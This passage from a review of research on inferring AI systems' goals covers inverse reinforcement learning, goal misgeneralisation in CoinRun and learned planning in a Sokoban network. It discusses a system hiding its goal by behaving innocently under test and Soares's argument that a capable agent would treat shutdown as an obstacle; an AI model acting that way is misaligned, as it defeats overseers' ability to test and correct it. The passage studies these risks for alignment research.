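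Shimi's later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, takes a more moderate position. It says that goals matter because of the range of behaviour they lead to, so researchers should try to describe that range. But it adds that they will probably have to look inside a system to check whether it has a goal. A commenter asked about a system that hides its goal by behaving innocently for a while. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to pursue the goal to achieve it. That is true of its complete behaviour, but testers see only a sample, which might include only the innocent part.

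MEG is also limited in practice because it describes behaviour only in the situations tested. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the task in different places and get very different scores. MEG alone also can't distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to tell the two apart.

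### Do long tasks require wanting?

In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI that can complete long, difficult projects will almost inevitably act as though it wants things. Soares means that the AI will bring about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever its internal states. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

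Soares argues that long projects in the real world keep going wrong in unexpected ways. A system that changed its aim after every setback would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. That target may not be the one its developers intended. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, for example, and people went on to invent birth control. On this view, if the developers tried to shut the system down, it would treat them as another obstacle.

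Part of this is true almost by definition. Few policies can complete a hard project, so a system that does will usually have a high MEG for the project's outcome. The more interesting question is whether it would keep the same target if its instructions changed. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thinks Soares overstates the connection. A system might be good at working out which action would produce the most of anything we name. If we asked it about paperclips and then about staples, it might answer both questions without wanting either. Another commenter found Soares's argument more plausible for carrying out plans, which involves constant surprises, than for design work.

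Some participants compared language model agents to an employee who thinks only about today's work while a manager with long-term plans keeps assigning new tasks. A defender of Soares replied that such an agent still wants whatever its prompt specifies, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. MEG supports this reply if the target variables include the instruction. But an agent whose wants are set by its latest instruction might also stop when told to. The prediction that it would resist being shut down assumes that it has a target that stays the same when its instructions change, and success at long tasks doesn't show that it has one.

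## Why behaviour alone may not identify the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy and a description of the environment and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. It is useful for tasks like driving, which people can do without being able to say exactly what they are aiming for.

Many possible goals always fit the same observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the causes into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers differences that no behaviour could reveal, such as the units of reward. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because an agent that gains nothing from any choice may do anything. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Further experiments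 can reduce this second kind.

### Different rewards, same choices

A reward function can change a great deal without affecting the best policy. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the right room in the two-room maze has a potential of 2, everything else has 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

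| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the left room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enter the right room | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Drink the water | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.4 |

With the new rewards, turning left is still worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and turning right is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1.4) = 0.54. The value of turning right doesn't change because the 1.8 the mouse gets for entering the right room is cancelled by a loss of 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.8. But someone who saw only the new rewards might think that the mouse loves the right room and hates water.

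Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind never changes the best policy. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. They wanted to help agents learn. Designers often add extra rewards as hints, and a careless hint can change the goal. If we gave the mouse an extra reward of 1.8 for entering the right room and subtracted nothing when it left, turning right would be worth 2.34, and the mouse would go for the water.

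Watching the mouse learn might not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that two learners make the same updates if one receives shaping rewards and the other receives none but starts with the potentials added to its stored values. For a broad class of policies, they also behave identically. So a mouse that receives a bonus for entering the right room could behave just like one that gets no bonus but starts out too optimistic about that room.

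The best policy stays the same under the new rewards, but a mouse that doesn't follow it may behave differently. A mouse that considered only the next step would have no preference between the rooms under the original rewards and would go right under the new ones. So to infer a reward from behaviour, we have to know something about how the mouse makes decisions.

### Separating wants from mistakes

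Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer both what a person wants and how they make decisions from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy π. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

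For every reward function there is a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. At least four pairs fit a mouse that always chooses cheese over water:

| How the mouse decides | What it gets reward for |
|---|---|
| Finds the plan with the highest return | cheese 1, water 0.6 |
| Finds the plan with the lowest return | cheese −1, water −0.6 |
| Ignores reward and does what this mouse does | nothing |
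| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | doing what this mouse does |

The last pair uses the trivial utility function that Shah's objection relies on. All four pairs predict the same behaviour in every maze, so testing the mouse in more mazes won't show which one is correct.

Choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, as people usually do with competing theories, may not identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the last two pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. If the shortest program for the policy is 1,000 bits long and the extra code takes 50, these pairs need at most 1,050 bits, and no other fitting pair can be much shorter.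 A planner with a target is often shorter than a list of moves, but the program for the policy can contain that planner too, so the last two pairs are still almost as short. Simplicity barely separates the first two pairs either, since the second only adds a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that the correct pair for people is considerably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details. If the correct pair is generally more complicated, a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong one. An AI that adopted the reversed reward would try to give people what they least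 want.

One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The correct pair would be the simplest in a language that had a one-letter name for it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The reply is of little practical use, because we would need to know the correct pair before choosing a language that favours it.

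Another weakness is that the correct pair is only conjectured to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. This is probably false for simple software, since the A* mouse's real search and target are about as short as any description of its behaviour. But the degenerate pairs would then be roughly as simple as the correct one, so we still couldn't use simplicity to tell which pair is correct.

One might also object that the reversed pair just describes the same mouse in another way. A program that minimises a quantity does the same thing as one that maximises its negative, and it would be strange to ask which it really wants. This objection is convincing for the mouse, especially if wanting an outcome just means steering towards it, but less so for someone who keeps trying and failing to give up smoking. They may want to smoke, or they may want to stop but lack self-control, and the difference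 matters to anyone who wants to help them.

People do make such judgements about one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Many IRL methods assume, as MEG does, that people make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often. If someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, these methods can treat it as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions will be enough.

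The argument concerns only what follows from a policy, so it doesn't affect a tester who can read an explicit planner's source code.

### Reaching the coin or going right

Even the people who choose an AI system's reward may not know which goal it has learned. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a model-free policy on this game, with 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

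When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as though it has a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point.

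Instead of learning to go right or to reach the coin, the agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. The researchers tested this by letting it walk through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. However, the critic, which had estimated future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor also missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so "go right" may not describe its behaviour perfectly.

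Similar problems arose in mazes. One agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. Another agent received reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its on-screen inventory.

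More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

Such small changes are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two kinds of maze kept pursuing the substitute until such levels made up about 10% of the total, while 1% was enough in the third.

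They also proved that training may fail to teach the intended goal when only a small share of levels separates it from the substitute. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may stop at that policy. Someone who watches the agent on a single level that separates the goals can still see that it pursues the substitute.

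Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing training levels according to regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, so it gets more practice on them. Their most flexible method prevented misgeneralisation even when such levels made up only 0.001% of the original set, but it needed the exact best score for each level. When it estimated that score instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the mazes with keys and chests.

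### Known goal, unknown beliefs

Behaviour can be hard to predict even when we know what a system wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment. The paper calls such an AI "grounded" in its training environment.

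A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The table shows two world models the AI might have, with "R" for patients who recover.

| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | No drug: A | No drug: B | Drug, model 1: A | Drug, model 1: B | Drug, model 2: A | Drug, model 2: B |
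|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | – | R | – | R | – | R |
| 2 | poor | – | R | – | – | R | – |
| 3 | poor | R | – | – | R | R | – |
| 4 | good | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 5 | poor | – | – | – | R | R | – |
| Recovery rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, so the AI's observations and behaviour in training can't show which model it has. With the drug, an AI with model 1 would choose B and an AI with model 2 would choose A.

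These are only two of the possible models, but we can calculate the limits for all of them. Types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure anyway, so the AI already knows how they respond. B cures both types and A cures only type 4, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The AI has never seen the other 60% of patients when their blood pressure was good, and its beliefs about them could change B's lead by anything from −0.6 to +0.6.

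Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the expected results of two decisions the preference gap. The gap in favour of B is at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A is at least −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. We could rule out A only if the first number were above zero, and B only if the second were. Neither is, so the AI might choose either treatment. This also limits what we could infer about its goal. If it gave these patients A and they did badly, we might suspect that it didn't want them to recover, when it had a false belief about the drug.

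The bounds get wider under more realistic assumptions.

| Assumption about the AI | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the training probabilities exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be slightly wrong (distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Pursues a substitute that is present in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Pursues something with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

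A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last row we learn nothing from the behaviour in training. We also learn nothing if the AI knows that something affecting blood pressure has changed but neither the AI nor the observer knows how. But watching an AI that is grounded in several environments can narrow the bounds. In this example, we could rule out a treatment if its disadvantage among the familiar patients were larger than the share of unfamiliar ones.

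### Choosing the test environments

A tester who can design new environments can learn much more than one who only watches. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x in a grid. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little. They then rearrange the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent goes to y, it values y too, and the tester can use the distances to estimate roughly how much.

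Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments identifies the whole reward function, apart from its units, if the tester can make any action lead anywhere. The tester first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it choices between pairs, then compares every other state with gambles between those two. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1, an empty room at 0 and water at an unknown amount. We offer it water for certain or a 50% chance of cheese, and it takes the water, so water is worth more than 0.5. It then prefers a 75% chance of cheese to the water, so water is worth less than 0.75. Each choice halves the range, and ten choices narrow it to about 0.001. The tester can test many states at once in one environment, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

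This result avoids the earlier problems by making strong assumptions. The agent always acts optimally, which excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's other planners. Reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, which excludes shaping, because a shaping reward also depends on the state the agent came from. The agent also knows how each new environment works, so the medical AI's problem doesn't arise.

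Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the experimenter could change a 10-by-10 grid only by building walls. One square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of many attempts.

### Recovering a world model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires a model of the environment as the agent understands it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that a tester can sometimes recover this model from behaviour too. Their method uses a policy and known goals to find a world model. Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy, and IRL uses a policy and a world model to find a goal.

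This test applies to an agent that accepts a goal as input and can achieve many multi-step goals. The tester gives it a choice between two goals and sees which it pursues. Suppose a mouse on ice moves in its chosen direction with some unknown probability. We ask it to succeed either in at least seven of ten attempts or in at most six, and it must commit to one of these goals with its first move. If it chooses "at least seven", and then chooses "at most seven" when the alternative is "at least eight", its policy implies a probability of about 0.7.

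Richens and colleagues proved that if the agent's policy has a failure rate of at most δ compared with the best possible agent, for all goals with up to n steps, it determines each transition probability P with an error of no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and at most 0.022 for goals of 1,001 steps. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered their environment with a low average error.

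The theorem does not cover myopic agents, which only have to achieve goals with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. An example would be a recommendation system that optimised only for the next click.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, only that its policy contains the information. Nor does it solve the problem of the medical AI, because the recovered model predicts what follows each action but may not show which of two things that change together causes the other. An agent can achieve many goals in a familiar environment without knowing this, but may need to know it when a new drug changes one of the two things.

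In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that an agent can be reliable at all goals. They prove that if an agent's policy is not optimal, its failure rate comes arbitrarily close to 100% on some sufficiently long goals. Small weaknesses add up over many steps, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each step is only 37% as likely to complete 100 steps.

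They therefore check one transition at a time, such as opening a door with a key. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on these goals, its policy must contain an accurate estimate of that probability. In their experiments with 100-step goals, this reduced the maximum error to 0.67 percentage points, from 5.31 under the earlier theorem. But the tester needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass.

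Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. A tester who assumes that the agent is competent might therefore attribute the wrong beliefs to it. In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent reached them by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The agent had planned every route with the same algorithm, so the difference came from what it knew about the maze. A tester who concluded that the agent cared less about the pen and paper would be mistaken.

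### Which systems meet the assumptions

The positive results apply to some systems much better than others.

| System | Acts almost optimally for a fixed reward | Understands a new test environment | Accepts many multi-step goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit planner | yes, if its search is thorough | yes, if we give it a correct map | yes, if its target can express them |
| Model-based learner | roughly, in familiar situations | only after learning about it | usually not |
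| Model-free policy | often in training, less reliably elsewhere | only as far as its training carries over | only if it trained with goals as inputs |
| Prompted language model agent | not in general | partly, from the prompt and its training | yes, but it does worse on harder tasks |

Explicit planners come closest to meeting Amin and Singh's assumptions. For the A* mouse, the method would mainly help someone who could change the maze and the map but couldn't see the program.

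Model-based learners only partly meet the assumptions. The tests with changed rewards showed that MuZero's choices can reflect old value estimates, so a reward it no longer receives may explain its behaviour. RP1 accepts new goals only as images of an end state, so a tester couldn't ask it for the sequences that Richens and colleagues use.

We can run the same model-free policy in thousands of environments. This is enough to reject a specific candidate goal, such as "reach the coin", if we also check that the policy can detect the coin and get to it. Establishing the whole reward function is much harder, because the policy may behave badly in a strange environment for reasons unrelated to its goal.

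Language model agents accept a wide range of instructions, which suits them to the method of Richens and colleagues. A tester could give an agent known goals, recover what its policy implies about the environment, and use the result to interpret its behaviour when the goal is unknown. But the agent would have to be reliable on the test goals, and the model that Arghal and colleagues tested became less reliable as the grids grew. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward stays the same across tests, whereas a language model agent may pursue a different goal when its prompt changes.

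## Planning inside networks trained without a planner

A lookup table can copy a planner's moves, so a record of behaviour may not show whether a system searches. Nobody programs search into a model-free policy, but training might produce it anyway, because searching is a good way to earn reward in some tasks. People could therefore also wrongly assume that a trained network doesn't search.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If the network it produces also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, a word they coined as the opposite of "meta-optimiser". The definition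 depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is what training rewards, the mesa-objective is what the network's own search optimises for, and the behavioural objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, the base objective was to reach the coin and the behavioural objective was roughly to go right. The agent had a mesa-objective only if it ran a search, and researchers couldn't tell whether it did by moving the coin.

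### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

The best-studied candidate for a mesa-optimiser plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game with a model-free method. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. DRC solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, while three networks with planning built into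 their structure solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, looking for three signs: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. To test the third, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

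This suggests that DRC does useful computation while it waits, but doesn't show what that computation is. Waiting might just give information time to cross the board, or learned rules of thumb might give better answers after several rounds. High scores don't show that DRC plans either, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that even a system with a built-in world model can do well when that model is poor.

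### Three conditions for learned planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent doesn't need a separate world model to make these predictions.

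To find out whether the network forms plans, the researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. Each "1x1" probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and had 160 adjustable weights, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. These probes were much more accurate than probes that read the board directly, and including the neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores its expected moves at the squares where they will happen. When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

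Habit can make an agent's moves predictable, so how the predictions change is better evidence of planning than predictability alone. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the network's own computation. The agent also began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when plans that the probes could read appeared.

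The network also seems to walk in circles to gain time for this computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced circles with waits of the same length, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

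The evidence for the second condition, evaluating plans, is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the arrows first follow a short but blocked route and then switch to a longer one, or in which two boxes exchange targets. These revisions suggest that the network detects a problem with its first plan, but a process that only made the arrows more accurate over time would also produce them.

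For the third condition, the researchers steered the network in levels they had designed with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probes' direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

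| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions did far better on average than random ones, so the network uses the information they capture. But the random results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked fairly often. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it.

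These were 200 levels of each type, all based on 25 handmade designs. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and a more precise way of editing the activations. Editing the plan for a box changed its next push as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Many of the failures were pushes that would have got the box stuck. Editing the plan for the agent's own steps worked much less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. The agent's path may matter less because it mostly follows from where the boxes have to go.

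### How the network builds a plan

Probes can find a plan without showing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process through the network's weights. They examined all 96 channels in its memory, each of which holds one number per square, and found that 59 represent the plan. They called these path channels. One of them, for example, is active at a square if a box there will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

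To check these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

A plan starts at both ends. Weights that respond to the colours of boxes and targets activate the path channels beside them. Small grids of weights called plan extension kernels then lengthen each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Suppose a corridor has eight squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 8. The last push has to start from square 7. In a simplified version of the circuit, the channel for "push right" fills up like this:

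| Updates | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 7 |
| 1 | 1–2 and 6–7 |
| 2 | 1–3 and 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–7 |

Working forwards from the box alone would take six updates. Other kernels turn corners by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue paths straight ahead. Negative signals at targets and walls stop a path from extending too far.

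The kernels encode the game's rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. They are therefore part of a world model, which the network learned without having one built in.

The same kernels remove dead ends. When a path hits a wall, the wall produces a negative value, which the kernels carry back along the path, erasing its last few squares. A different route can then grow from an earlier fork. In one level, a path working backwards from the target went straight on at a fork, turned right and ran into a wall. The negative value spread back to the fork, and the network found the correct route by turning there instead. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

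They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values have other uses in those channels, such as choosing between routes. Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

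This circuit provides much of the evidence for evaluation that the earlier work lacked. The network develops alternatives, detects that some fail, and drops those. The circuit also explains a failure on boards much larger than the ones in training, where the activity faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of a plan never met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

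### Where is the goal?

In the A* program, we could change the destination by replacing one stored target. The Sokoban network contains a plan that can be edited, but the edits did not change its goal of getting boxes onto targets, so the goal must lie outside the plan. When Bush and colleagues steered the agent onto the long route, it still put the boxes on the targets. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it.

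Eight of the channels mainly mark where the targets are, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. Writing a false target into them, like changing the cheese channels in the maze network, would change where the network detects a target, not what it does with targets. The 2024 study came closer to a swap with a probe for the next target, but editing the activations along that probe's directions had the intended effect in only 13.2% of cases at best. This doesn't rule out a preferred next target, because the edit changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

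The path channels are another candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues compare their activity to a learned value function, because targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activity. But this "value" leaves out the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step. To show this, they gave the network two unfinished plans for the same box, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer route, whose activity was stronger. When the longer plan was missing three squares instead, the network chose the shorter one.

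The network normally takes short routes because their two ends meet sooner, not because it compares lengths. Inverse reinforcement learning on its ordinary behaviour would probably suggest that it dislikes long routes, but nothing in the path channels represents that dislike. So the behavioural objective and the mesa-objective can differ even when the agent does exactly what its designers intended.

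The importance of targets is encoded mostly in the network's weights. Some weights start paths beside anything with the target's colour, and others stop paths there. To swap the goal itself, we could edit both sets to respond to a different kind of square, then see whether the network pushes boxes onto those squares instead. The published experiments edit the network's plans but not what counts as a target. Such a swap might also fail simply because the network's learned ways of avoiding stuck boxes may depend on the targets too.

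By 2025 the researchers had concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser, after finding competing routes and the mechanism that selects between them. Their 2024 study had found no sign that the network compared complete plans by their value, though they had low confidence in this. A probe for the value of plans had failed, and the time the network needed for a level didn't track the number of positions that an A* search would examine.

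The case that the network searches is now good, but the case that it has an "explicitly represented" objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, is weaker. The network has nothing that corresponds to a table of points or a description of a solved puzzle, only a tendency to connect boxes to targets and strengthen the connections that work. It is at best a partial case under the structural definition from the section on explicit planners, which requires a goal that we can separate from the process pursuing it. It is also unclear how much this matters for safety. Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that pursue a consistent but harmful objective, and they acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having a consistent objective.

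### Beyond one network and one game

DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has a place for every square and its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, which is also where boxes move. Few real tasks divide so neatly into squares. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a comparable recurrent network without DRC's grid layout solved only 74% of the levels.

The explanation of the circuit is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan. The main mechanisms seem stable, since path channels and plan extension kernels also appeared in four other DRC networks that they trained separately.

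*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) partly checks the earlier findings. Du and Chung gave a trained Sokoban network to teams of AI agents without web access and asked them whether it forms plans. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did best on the probe findings and missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. However, the models behind the agents may have read that paper in training, and Chung was an author of both studies.

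There is less evidence from other networks and games. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent that uses a ResNet, a network without recurrence. The 2024 study also found a plan that influences behaviour in a ResNet, but most of its other findings did not hold for that network. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

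In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents in a setting much less like a puzzle. In their game, ForageWorld, an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but it sees only a 9-by-11 window. After exploring a new arena, the trained agents returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear decoder applied to an agent's recurrent memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

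Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour, but it meets the three conditions less well than the Sokoban results do. An agent could choose good patches by applying learned rules to what it remembers, without comparing possible futures. Its future position may also be predictable because it has regular habits. The researchers also trained the agents to report their own position. Without that training, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. So reward alone didn't produce the map-like memory that the decoder relied on.

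The test that worked in Sokoban is missing here. If the decoded future position is part of a plan, changing its representation inside the network should send the agent to a different patch.

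## Networks that find a better move and play another

Even if changing the decoded position sent the ForageWorld agent to a different patch, that might not settle whether a plan controls where it goes, because something can influence an action without deciding it. A passenger who says "turn left" influences the driver, but the driver may still turn right. So when someone claims a network contains a plan or a goal, we should ask which of three claims they mean.

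| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It is represented | The activations carry information about it | Train a probe, and compare it with a probe on an untrained network |
| It is influential | Changing that information changes how likely the action is | Patch, erase or steer the activations |
| It is decisive | The network acts on it even when other influences favour a different action | Find cases of conflict and see which action wins |

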